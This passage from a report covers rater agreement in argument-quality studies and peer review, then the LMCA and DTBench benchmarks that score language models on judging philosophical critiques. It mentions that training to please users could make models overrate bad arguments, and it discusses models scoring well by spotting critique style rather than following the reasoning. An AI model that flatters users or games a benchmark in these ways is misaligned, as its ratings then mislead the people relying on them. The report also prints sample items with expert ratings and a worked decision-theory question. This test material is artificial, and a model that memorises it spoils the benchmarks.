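Gretz, Friedman and colleagues used many more raters and a much simpler question in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019). They collected 30,497 arguments of at most 210 characters on 71 topics. Ten online workers read each argument and said whether, regardless of their own opinion, they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech.

To combine the answers, the researchers gave more weight to some workers than to others. A worker's weight was their average kappa with other workers who had rated at least 50 of the same arguments. The argument's score was then

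score = total weight of workers who said yes ÷ total weight of all workers who answered

If six workers with weights of 0.05 say yes and four with weights of 0.20 say no, the weighted score is 0.3 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.27, while the unweighted average is 0.6. When the two methods disagreed about which of two arguments was better, a new set of workers sided with the weighted score 59% of the time.

Weighting workers' ratings helps a little, but it also rewards conformity, since the ratings of a worker who notices a flaw that the others miss will count for less. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the related practice of excluding raters who disagree with their peers, because this treats every difference of opinion as an error.

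The average kappa between workers was only 0.12. Crowd workers agreed about as little on the texts that Wachsmuth's experts had rated. For overall quality, Romberg and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.44 among the experts, 0.23 among students, 0.14 among crowd workers and 0.12 for all three groups together. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had reported 0.41 for the same students, but when an argument had more than three ratings, they kept only the three that agreed best.

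### Essays, research papers and intelligence reports

People usually agree no more about the quality of longer work than about short arguments, even though short arguments leave out a lot that a reader might want to know.

In a study of student essays described by Wachsmuth and colleagues, markers scored the strength of each essay's argument on a seven-step scale. Their scores were within one step of each other 67% of the time. Two markers choosing at random would be that close 39% of the time, or more often if both favoured the middle of the scale.

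*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so differences between manuscripts accounted for about a third of the variance in reviewers' ratings. The average kappa was 0.17 in the studies that reported it. The true figures may be lower, since larger studies tended to find less agreement. According to *The present and future of peer review*, reviewers agree no better in the natural sciences than in the humanities.

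NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent a sample of submissions to two committees that worked independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report on the larger experiment, which covered 882 papers in 2021. One can describe the result in several ways:

- The committees agreed about whether to accept 77% of the papers.
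- Chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so kappa was about 0.35.
- The committees' average scores correlated at 0.59.
- About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

Even the 77% overstates how often the committees agreed, because it includes 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees agreed on 73%, and kappa was about 0.31. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee picked 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists.

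The closest study to the marking of philosophy essays is *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019). Its 15 raters had research degrees or were working towards them, mostly in the humanities, and all had experience of marking essays. Each rater assessed the reasoning in 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a rubric that US intelligence agencies apply to their analysts' work. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.37.

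| What people judged | Agreement | What the figure compares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short debate texts | alpha 0.44 | Three experts' scores for overall quality | Mirzakhmedova and colleagues |
| Arguments of up to 210 characters | kappa 0.12 | Pairs of crowd workers' yes-or-no answers | Gretz and colleagues |
| Student essays | 67% within one step | Markers' scores on a seven-step scale | Wachsmuth and colleagues |
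| Journal manuscripts | intraclass correlation 0.34 | Individual reviewers' ratings | Bornmann and colleagues |
| Machine learning papers | correlation 0.59 | Average scores from two committees | Beygelzimer and colleagues |
| Intelligence reports | intraclass correlation 0.37 | Individual raters' total marks | Marcoci and colleagues |

### Why raters disagree

An agreement statistic can't be used on its own to tell why people disagreed. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, had crowd workers make 9,702 comparisons between excerpts from political debates and found an alpha of 0.19. They attribute the disagreement to people's beliefs, tastes and standards rather than to noise, but people who clicked at random would also produce a low alpha. Researchers can test this by having the same people rate the same items again some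 weeks later. People with unusual but firm standards will mostly repeat their first ratings, unlike people who weren't paying attention.

Carelessness is probably not the main cause of the low agreement about quality in the data that Gretz and colleagues collected. The same workers also judged which side each argument supported, with an average kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.12 for quality. They must have read the arguments at least well enough to identify the side.

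Raters can also read the same words differently. The paragraph about bottles says both that they "should not be legal" and that they are good in an emergency. A reader who takes this as a ban with an exception will find it more coherent than one who takes it as a contradiction. Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation caused much more disagreement among their raters than differences of intuition did.

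Two people who read a text in the same way may still apply different standards. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026), two students labelled the effects of 100 changes to the context of an argument. They agreed in 75% of cases (kappa = 0.57), and the researchers suspect that one student counted only the larger effects. One of Wachsmuth's experts scored the text about bottles lower than the other two experts did on most dimensions. A rater in Marcoci and colleagues' study suggested that a box-ticking marker might call a report good for offering even very weak evidence, while a marker more concerned with quality might call it poor.

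The remaining cause is what raters already believe, and it is the most troublesome one for philosophy.

### Rating the conclusion instead of the argument

The clearest evidence that beliefs distort ratings comes from logic puzzles, which have right answers. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. When the argument was valid, they accepted 89% of the believable conclusions and 56% of the unbelievable ones. When it was invalid, they accepted 71% of the believable conclusions and 10% of the unbelievable ones.

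Experts' judgments can also depend on whether they agree with the conclusion. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers for a psychology journal versions of a manuscript with the same methods but different results. The reviewers were much harsher when the results went against their own theoretical views. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies of online debates in which persuasion often depended more on the audience's personality or ideology than on the debaters' language.

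It is hard to say how much of this is a mistake when the arguments are philosophical. Someone shown a valid argument that nobody ever knows anything might reasonably conclude that one of the premises must be false, even if they can't yet say which, and give the premises a low mark. But they would be wrong to deny that the conclusion follows from the premises. A rubric can separate these judgments by asking first how well the premises would support the conclusion if they were true, and then how believable they are. It is a bias if a rater's view of the conclusion affects their answer to the first question.

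Researchers need to know what the raters believe to detect the bias. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets of argument quality and found only five that recorded the raters' stance on the issues. A test-maker who recorded raters' stances could check whether opponents of a conclusion rate the arguments for it lower than supporters do.

### What raises agreement

Training and better rubrics seem to help, but none of these studies compared trained raters with similar untrained ones. Wachsmuth's experts agreed more after the researchers rewrote the rubric, but there were also fewer experts, rating different texts. The raters of intelligence reports had two hours of training, in which small groups marked sample reports and argued until they reached a common interpretation. Their individual reliability was still only 0.37.

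Removing a bad criterion from a rubric can make ratings more reliable. One criterion in the intelligence rubric was effective use of visual information, which had little to do with the others. When Marcoci and colleagues left it out, the reliability of three raters' average marks rose from 0.61 to 0.76, about as much as it would have risen if they had doubled the number of raters.

A rubric can also raise agreement by rewarding things that are easy to spot. Some of the raters complained that their rubric gave marks for headings. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 journals, reviewers agreed about a manuscript's flow and structure 72% of the time, but about whether the data supported its conclusions only 53%. An editor could raise agreement by dropping the question about conclusions, but would then know less about what matters most.

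Another approach is to ask which of two arguments is better, so that a harsh rater and a lenient one can give the same answer. Researchers often turn such choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength θ. The probability that a rater prefers argument A to argument B is

e^θ(A) ÷ (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

The probability is 50% if the strengths are equal and about 73% if A is ahead by 1. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) reports that rating single arguments and comparing pairs gave fairly consistent results.

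Pairwise comparison helps more when differences in harshness cause more of the disagreement. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) estimated three sources of variance in about 6,000 review scores from NeurIPS 2014: what all of a paper's reviewers shared (1.28), each reviewer's harshness (0.24), and each reviewer's personal opinion of the paper (1.27). Harshness accounts for only 9% of the total, so removing it would raise the reliability of a single reviewer from 0.46 to 0.50.

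### Averaging

The most dependable way to raise reliability is to use more raters. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and choose units in which the variance of a single rating is 1. If one rater's reliability is r, the true values have a variance of r and the errors have a variance of 1 − r. Averaging k raters leaves the true values alone and divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is

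r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of several raters' average score from the reliability of a single rater. If one rater has a reliability of 0.3, the average of five raters has a reliability of about 0.68, and the average of ten about 0.81. Reaching 0.9 takes 21 raters.

The formula fits the data well. For the intelligence reports, it predicts a reliability of 0.78 with six raters and 0.90 with fifteen, and Marcoci and colleagues found 0.77 and 0.90. Gretz and colleagues split their ten workers into two groups of five and found that the groups' scores correlated at 0.42. Given the average kappa of 0.12, the formula predicts 0.41.

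Averaging also explains why the NeurIPS committees seem to agree better than the other raters in the table. Their correlation of 0.59 is between average scores, usually from at least three reviewers. Averages of three would correlate at 0.59 if a single reviewer's reliability were about 0.32, which is close to the figure for journals.

Averaging works this well only if the raters' errors are independent, and discussion can make them less so. Cortes and Lawrence note that their estimate of 0.50 for calibrated scores is close to the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores in 2014. But 0.50 applies to single reviewers, and with three reviewers per committee the averages should have correlated at 0.75. Perhaps reviewers of a paper on the same committee influenced one another, and so agreed with each other more than with the other committee's reviewers.

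In the 2021 experiment, too, the committees' average scores correlated about as strongly before the authors replied and the reviewers talked (0.575) as afterwards (0.586). For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Discussion may still help reviewers catch a misreading, but a test-maker should record everyone's ratings before it starts.

### Agreement is not correctness

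Now suppose that the raters share a bias, such as a preference for longer arguments. Quality accounts for 0.15 of the variance in each rating, the shared bias for another 0.15, and individual error for the remaining 0.70. Because the shared bias also makes the ratings agree, a single rater's reliability is still 0.3 and the average of ten raters still has a reliability of 0.81. If all of the agreement came from quality, that average would correlate with quality at 0.90. With the bias, it correlates at 0.64, and adding more raters cannot raise the correlation above 0.71.

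In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) found a length bias in an existing collection of arguments rated on 15 dimensions.

The crowd workers who judged debates for Robinson and colleagues may have shared a taste for fluency. The debates involved 13 students and nine AI systems built on models from 2024 and 2025. Individual workers agreed poorly, but the overall ranking was very stable, with all nine AI systems above every student. The researchers also ranked the debaters by formal rules, under which a debater wins when the opponent concedes or withdraws their opening claim. On that ranking, the AI systems did much worse and the students were competitive. The formal ranking doesn't measure correctness either, since a stubborn debater who never gives in can't lose. Still, the contrast suggests that the workers' thousands of judgments precisely measured how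 persuasive the debaters sounded rather than how well they argued.

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and choose badly. To see whether real reviewers choose well, they looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

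Part of that contrast may be a statistical effect. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and scores are less reliable within such a narrow range. Citations are also a doubtful standard, because a paper can be cited often just because its topic is fashionable. But they come from outside the committee, so they can expose a bias that its members share.

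## Scoring AI systems against expert ratings of arguments

Researchers can test a language model by asking it to rate arguments that experts have already rated, then scoring how closely its ratings match theirs. Cooper and colleagues built the dataset LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) for this purpose. Each item has a position text, which defends a claim, and a critique of that text.

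The September 2025 paper that introduced the dataset describes 951 critiques of 442 position texts, with 1,458 ratings. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had expanded the dataset to 1,461 critiques of 560 position texts, with 2,140 ratings. Most of the published detail about how well the raters agree comes from the 2025 version.

### Judging a critique in context

The dataset is based on the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, and that they are easier still to judge as replies to a particular text. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could reply that our judgments about trolley cases depend on more than consequences, or that the theory has problems when the amount of good is infinite.

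People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on a lot about these two replies. Both are sensible if Alice hasn't already answered them. The trolley reply is an objection to something more central to the theory, but it will always depend on intuitions, while the reply about infinity is harder to dispute. If Alice had said she was only talking about finite amounts of good, the reply about infinity would be almost irrelevant. Nobody could judge how good Bob's reply was without knowing what Alice said.

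Cooper and colleagues support the general idea by pointing out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments. This agreement is weaker than the dataset requires, since a Kantian and a utilitarian might both assign the trolley problem to their students but disagree completely about how much damage it does to utilitarianism. The raters provide better evidence.

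Cooper and colleagues also assume that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions. Their dataset doesn't test this assumption, which they support by observing that people usually approach philosophical questions through arguments.

### Texts, critiques and raters

In the 2025 version, 168 of the position texts came from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote most of another 68, and the rest came from philosophy coursework, other datasets and the team itself. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory and AI safety. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the team's announcement of an early version, the texts ranged from a single line to essays of many pages. Only a small minority in that version were about AI safety or decision theory, the topics the team cared about most.

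Language models wrote about half of the critiques (478 of 951). The team generated a large number, had its best AI judges (language models that rate arguments) rate them all, and looked for those on which the judges disagreed most. It added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. This made the dataset harder for the best models of the time. But some items were included because particular models got them wrong, so those models and closely related ones may score lower than equally good models from other companies.

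Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Chi Nguyen 103, Lukas Gloor 43 and Lukas Finnveden 25. Rating a short critique of a short text usually took 5 to 15 minutes, and some critiques took more than half an hour, so the raters gave them much more care than crowd workers give two-sentence arguments.

### Aunt Dahlia and the seven ratings

Many philosophers since David Hume have held that no conclusion about what someone ought to do follows from premises that only describe facts. One position text in the dataset offers a counterexample: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The first premise describes a belief of Aunt Dahlia's, the second describes her beliefs as true, and the conclusion certainly follows.

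One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept the premise, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

Another critique concerns the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. For the argument to work, this premise has to cover her moral beliefs, so it implies that if she believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. That is a claim about what we ought to do, so the argument doesn't start from facts alone.

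Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen rated both critiques on seven scales from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's best models in mid-2025, rated the bad one as follows:

| Rating | What it measures | Bad critique: experts | Bad critique: Opus 4 | Good critique: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
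| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it means | 1 | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1 |

Opus 4's explanation states that the first premise only describes a belief, which refutes the critique. The model then wrote that the content of the belief introduces an "ought" anyway, and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues consider the mistake fairly typical in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models a few rated critiques first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

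A defender of the original argument could still insist that the second premise is purely factual, since it mentions no obligations. So even an expert who gives a rating of 1 is taking a side in a possible dispute. The flaw in the bad critique is much harder to deny, and low ratings of bad arguments may generally be safer than high ratings of good ones.

The rubric gives strength and centrality fairly exact meanings. If their product is 0.25, a reader who had been completely convinced by the position text should be 75% confident in it after reading the critique. Suppose a text says that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either of them is. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. A critique that refutes X reduces this to 50%, which is a third lower, so its centrality is about one third.

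Raters start the overall rating from the same product, then adjust it for qualities such as insight and clarity. A critique that makes one successful objection and several failed ones gets the same strength score as the successful objection would alone, but it loses marks for correctness. Appeals to authority add no strength, so a critique of dualism, the view that the mind isn't physical, gets a strength of 0 if it says only that most philosophers reject dualism.

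Strength and centrality are hard to separate in practice. One position text recommends approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, and claims that it frees voters from thinking strategically. A critique points out that voters still have to decide where to draw the line between candidates. Four raters gave the critique strengths from 0.55 to 0.94 and centralities from 0.33 to 0.50. But raters who gave it a higher strength tended to give it a lower centrality, and the four products of strength and centrality all fell between 0.21 and 0.34. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they score models.

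### Turning ratings into a score

The obvious way to score a model is to average the squared differences between its ratings and the experts', but this rewards cautious ratings. Suppose the experts give every critique either 0 or 1, and a model can tell which is which 70% of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, it will be off by 1 in 30% of cases, so its average squared error is 0.30. A model that answers 0.5 every time, without reading the critiques, gets 0.25. The first model could reduce its error to 0.21 by answering 0.3 and 0.7 instead, though its judgment would be no better. On the real dataset in 2025, the average rating was a little over 0.3, and only a few of the best models did better than giving that rating every time.

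Cooper and colleagues avoid this by checking how the model orders different critiques of the same text. Their weighted pairwise ranking error compares two critiques at a time. The penalty is 0 if the model puts them in the same order as the experts, the gap between the experts' ratings if it reverses them, and half that gap if it rates them equally. The error for a position text is the average penalty over all its pairs of critiques.

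Say the experts rate critiques A, B and C at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model rates them at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2:

| Pair | Gap between experts' ratings | Model's order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | Reversed | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.8 | Correct | 0 |
| B and C | 0.4 | Correct | 0 |

The error is 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.13. Random guessing would add half of each gap on average, for an error of about 0.27.

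On the 2025 dataset, random guessing scored 0.173. Many critiques of the same text have similar ratings, so ranking a pair in the wrong order often adds little to the error score. A score of 0.08 is therefore worse than it looks, because it means that a model got about 23% of the comparisons wrong, counting large rating gaps more heavily than small ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The ranking error can't use a position text that has only one critique, and a text whose critiques are all bad adds little. In 2025, this left 255 texts and 856 pairs. It also ignores everything except the overall rating. Cooper and colleagues' other measure, the custom weighted loss, covers more of the data:

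loss = 0.5 × error in overall + 0.2 × error in (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × error in clarity + 0.1 × error in correctness + 0.05 × error in dead weight + 0.05 × error in single issue

(If the expert rated a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the clarity and overall ratings count, each with half the weight.) Opus 4's rating of the bad Aunt Dahlia critique, compared with Cooper's, has a loss of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73.

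The two measures can rank models differently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered critiques better than OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, with a ranking error of 0.118 against 0.152, but did worse on the custom loss, at 0.375 against 0.312. This can happen when a model is good at telling which critique is better but scores them all too high.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now reports a simpler score. It is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The score doesn't penalize a model for rating all critiques too high by the same amount. But unlike the ranking error, it compares critiques of different texts, which matters if some kinds of critique are easy to recognize as bad.

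### How far the raters agreed

To check the ratings, Cooper and colleagues chose a random set of 52 critiques of 19 position texts. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52 critiques, Gloor rated 43 and Finnveden rated 23. None of the raters saw the others' ratings at first. They then discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings, spending seven to eight hours in two meetings and some more time in writing. Their instructions were to change a rating only because of a point about the text or critique, not just because the others disagreed.

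Cooper and colleagues measured how far everyone was from the group's final average, using the custom loss:

| Ratings | Distance from the group's final average |
|---|---|
| Raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Even before they talked, the raters were closer to the final average than GPT-5 was. But the comparison favours them, because each rater's own final ratings are part of the average. For example, a rater who is 0.20 away from the average of the other three and never changes their mind will be only 0.15 away from the average of all four.

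A comparison between individuals avoids this problem. Here the standard is Cooper's first ratings, and GPT-5 rated the same critiques as the person next to it:

| Rater | Critiques | Rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The human raters' ratings were between a fifth and a third closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were. This is a real but fairly small advantage over a model from August 2025.

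Discussion brought the raters closer together, as it nearly always does. It is less clear whether it made their ratings more accurate, since the raters knew and respected one another and may have given way despite the instructions. One result suggests that conformity doesn't fully explain the convergence. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Cooper reconsidered nearly all of her own for this set, and her distance from the average that the group later settled on fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Reviewing her ratings alone moved her most of the distance that discussion moved the other raters. However, Cooper had rated far more critiques than anyone else, and she may instead have persuaded the others of her revised opinions.

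Cooper's first ratings were among the furthest from the final average (0.123), perhaps because she had made many of them under earlier versions of the rubric. She also didn't know which critiques were in the set, while the other raters usually did and may have been more careful than normal. If most of her ratings in the rest of the dataset weren't reviewed in the same way, they are probably less accurate than the final ratings in this set.

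### Disagreements that discussion didn't settle

In nearly all cases of large disagreement, the raters' scores ended up within 0.3 of each other. In one case, raters came to agree closely on the strength of a critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is what we would expect if people can judge arguments separately from their conclusions, though a single case is weak evidence.

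Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters read the text differently and went on finding each other's readings implausible.

Another disagreement concerned a position text which says that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only the actions of others can make someone less free. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth. Neither can walk and neither could do anything about it, so it seems odd to call only the first free to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They differed over how intuitively compelling the comparison was, which more careful reading can't settle.

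In the third case, a position text recommends forcing every residential district to match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its four overall ratings were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation must already know that it limits people's choices, so the critique may not be news to them. Under the rubric, such a point is "priced in" and earns little credit. But someone could know about the right and still badly underestimate its importance.

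Background knowledge caused similar trouble elsewhere in the dataset. In one position text, the claim is that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person, and concludes that selection harms nobody because the selected child would otherwise never have existed. Many people find this compelling until they hear the standard objections. It was therefore unclear whether raters should judge the critique as someone new to the debate would, or as a philosopher who knows the objections would. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance the two perspectives but didn't always agree on how to do so.

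This last problem is awkward for a test of philosophical competence. Knowing the objections is part of the skill, but a rater who uses all of that knowledge would rate a good point low if it has a known answer.

### What a ceiling of 85 means

Since the experts' ratings contain errors, even a perfect judge of arguments wouldn't match them exactly. Cooper and colleagues use the agreement between experts to estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 (a correlation of 0.85).

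The attenuation formula turns this into a reliability. The true correlation between perfect ratings and whatever the experts are measuring is 1, and the perfect judge's own ratings have a reliability of 1. That leaves

0.85 = √(reliability of the experts' ratings)

so the reliability is 0.85², or about 0.72. Roughly 28% of the variation in the experts' ratings would then be error.

0.72 is high compared with other work on arguments. A single marker in Marcoci and colleagues' study of intelligence reports had a reliability of 0.37, and reaching 0.72 would require averaging the ratings of four or five markers. Careful raters and a detailed rubric probably explain part of the difference. The wide range of quality in LMCA, which contains many terrible critiques and some excellent ones, may explain another part. The same raters would presumably agree less if all the critiques came from good philosophy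 journals.

A human expert would probably score below the ceiling of 85. If two experts' ratings each have a reliability of 0.72 and their errors are independent, the ratings will correlate at 0.72, so one expert scored against the other would get about 72. This estimate is rough because the standard for some critiques is an average of several ratings. But it suggests that a model could judge these critiques better than the individual raters well before it reached 85.

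Some of the experts' agreement could also come from a shared bias. If 0.10 of the 0.72 reflects a common taste, perhaps for a certain style of decision theory, a perfect judge without that taste could reach a correlation of only √0.62, or about 0.79. An otherwise equally good model that had picked up the taste could reach 0.85, and so score higher despite being the worse philosopher.

### How models have scored

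When Cooper and colleagues tested how well models judged philosophical arguments in 2025, the models ranked much as they did in other comparisons at the time. The researchers had been unsure whether more capable models would do better, because training models to please users could make them rate bad arguments too highly, and safety training could make them less likely to question widely held ideas. GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error (0.080), followed by OpenAI's o3-pro (0.083) and Claude Opus 4.1 (0.090). Each figure had a margin of error of nearly 0.02, so these three were too close to separate. The older GPT-4o scored 0.146 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.158, not far from the 0.173 for random guessing.

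Stronger models scored higher on LMCA, which is reassuring, but they would also do so if LMCA measured only general ability. The Watson–Glaser has the same problem when used to test people. To show that LMCA measures something more specific, researchers would need models that are equally good at mathematics and coding but differ in their LMCA scores, and some evidence that the difference also appears in other philosophical work.

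By 2025, companies were training models to work through problems at length before answering, which had greatly improved their mathematics and coding. That year, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without this "thinking". It lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one, and no change was larger than 0.015. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess was that training on problems with checkable answers hadn't carried over to conceptual ones.

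The standard prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without "thinking" wrote out some reasoning first, and the comparison doesn't show that reasoning was useless. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later report on training a model with LMCA ratings, compared written reasoning with none. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.065 when it gave a rating straight away and 0.050, about a quarter lower, when it reasoned first. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller model, the error fell only from 0.108 to 0.100. The critiques weren't the same as in the 2025 tests, so 0.050 isn't strictly comparable with GPT-5's 0.080, but Opus 4.8 is very likely the better judge.

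According to Cooper and colleagues, the best models still scored well below 85 on LMCA as of August 2026. Claude Opus 5 led their combined index with 73.6. LMCA makes up 60% of that index, so even with full marks on the other tests, Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Extrapolating from past scores, Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

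### One rater and her colleagues

The expanded dataset depends on Cooper as much as the original did. She rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. There are only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques have just one rating. The answer key for more than half of the dataset is therefore one person's opinion, and a model whose ratings match Cooper's intuitions about cases like the missing legs will score higher than one whose ratings don't.

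The other raters' agreement shows that Cooper's judgments aren't merely personal, but these raters aren't independent of Cooper. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner all worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, by August 2026. According to *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Oesterheld has a doctorate in computer science and has published on decision theory in problems like Newcomb's. Academic decision theorists and members of LessWrong disagree about Newcomb's problem, and they might also disagree about which critiques of each side are good. Agreement among four colleagues can't show whether they would. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results, particularly where intuitions matter.

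AI judges have also had some influence on the answer key. Cooper and colleagues report that Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from the strongest models' ratings. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it misses those the models share. If Cooper and a model both overrate the same clever-sounding critique, she has no prompt to recheck it. Over time, this kind of rechecking would also move her ratings a little towards the models' ratings and raise the models' scores. Cooper thought that looking again helped her much more than the models' ratings did, so the effect is probably small.

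### Whether style gives the answer away

Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the team are almost always strong and have a recognizable style. After an early period, the team hid the source of each critique from the raters, but the raters could often tell when a language model had written one. Cooper and colleagues suspect a model could do well on the dataset by detecting such differences, without understanding the arguments.

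A rough calculation shows how well a judge could score by recognizing only whether a model wrote each critique. Suppose that half of the critiques are model-written, with an average rating of 0.15, that the other half average 0.55, and that ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 0.3. (The true averages may be closer together.) A judge who gave every critique its group's average would have a correlation of 0.55 with the experts, and so would score 55 without following any of the arguments.

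Models that haven't trained on the dataset don't seem to use this shortcut. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, style seemed to mislead Qwen 3.6-27B in the opposite direction. The model gave ratings of at least 0.9 to 29% of the 58 model-written critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower, but to only 10% of the 42 equally weak critiques by people. Fluent, confident prose may have raised its ratings, though the researchers had also selected some of the model-written critiques because other AI judges overrated them.

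The shortcut is a greater risk once a model has seen the experts' ratings, because it can learn which style goes with a low one. After training on some of the critiques, Qwen gave none of these weak ones a high rating. When the researchers tested it on reworded critiques, its ratings hardly changed and it kept its advantage over the untrained version, so it hadn't simply memorized the wording. However, rewording doesn't remove every clue to who wrote a critique, because a model-written critique that makes three vague objections still makes them after it is reworded.

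## Questions with known answers and tests of consistency

More than half of the critiques in LMCA have a rating from only one person, so a sceptic can object that a high score shows only that the model's judgments match Emery Cooper's taste. Test-makers can avoid relying on anyone's opinion of an argument in two ways. They can ask only questions whose answers follow from stated assumptions, so that people who disagree about the philosophy still agree on the answers. Or they can ask a model several related questions and check whether its answers are compatible, without knowing which are right.

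Cooper and colleagues built one test of each kind, DTBench and ACCoRD, and combined them with LMCA into a single score.

### Decision problems with agreed answers

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) has 537 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a copy of the agent has done or will do. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions.

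Two main camps disagree about such situations. Causal decision theorists recommend the action with the best effects. In Newcomb's problem they take both boxes, because their choice can't change what the predictor has already put in the closed one. Evidential decision theorists recommend the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. They take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find a million dollars in it.

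Both camps should give the same answer to the 407 questions that test capability, and Cooper independently checked every one. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Epoch AI leaves these out of the score because they have no objectively correct answers.

Here is a question in the style of the 407:

> Two versions of an AI model raise money for two different charities. Each must choose "keep", which earns its own charity $10, or "give", which earns the other charity $30. They can't communicate. In past trials, whichever option one version chose, the other chose the same one 60% of the time. Each version cares only about its own charity's income. What should it choose?

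- (A) Keep
- (B) Give
- (C) It depends on whether causal or evidential decision theory is correct

A causal decision theorist answers A at once, because keeping adds $10 whatever the other version does. An evidential decision theorist has to work out how much money to expect after each choice:

keep: $10 + 0.4 × $30 = $22

give: 0.6 × $30 = $18

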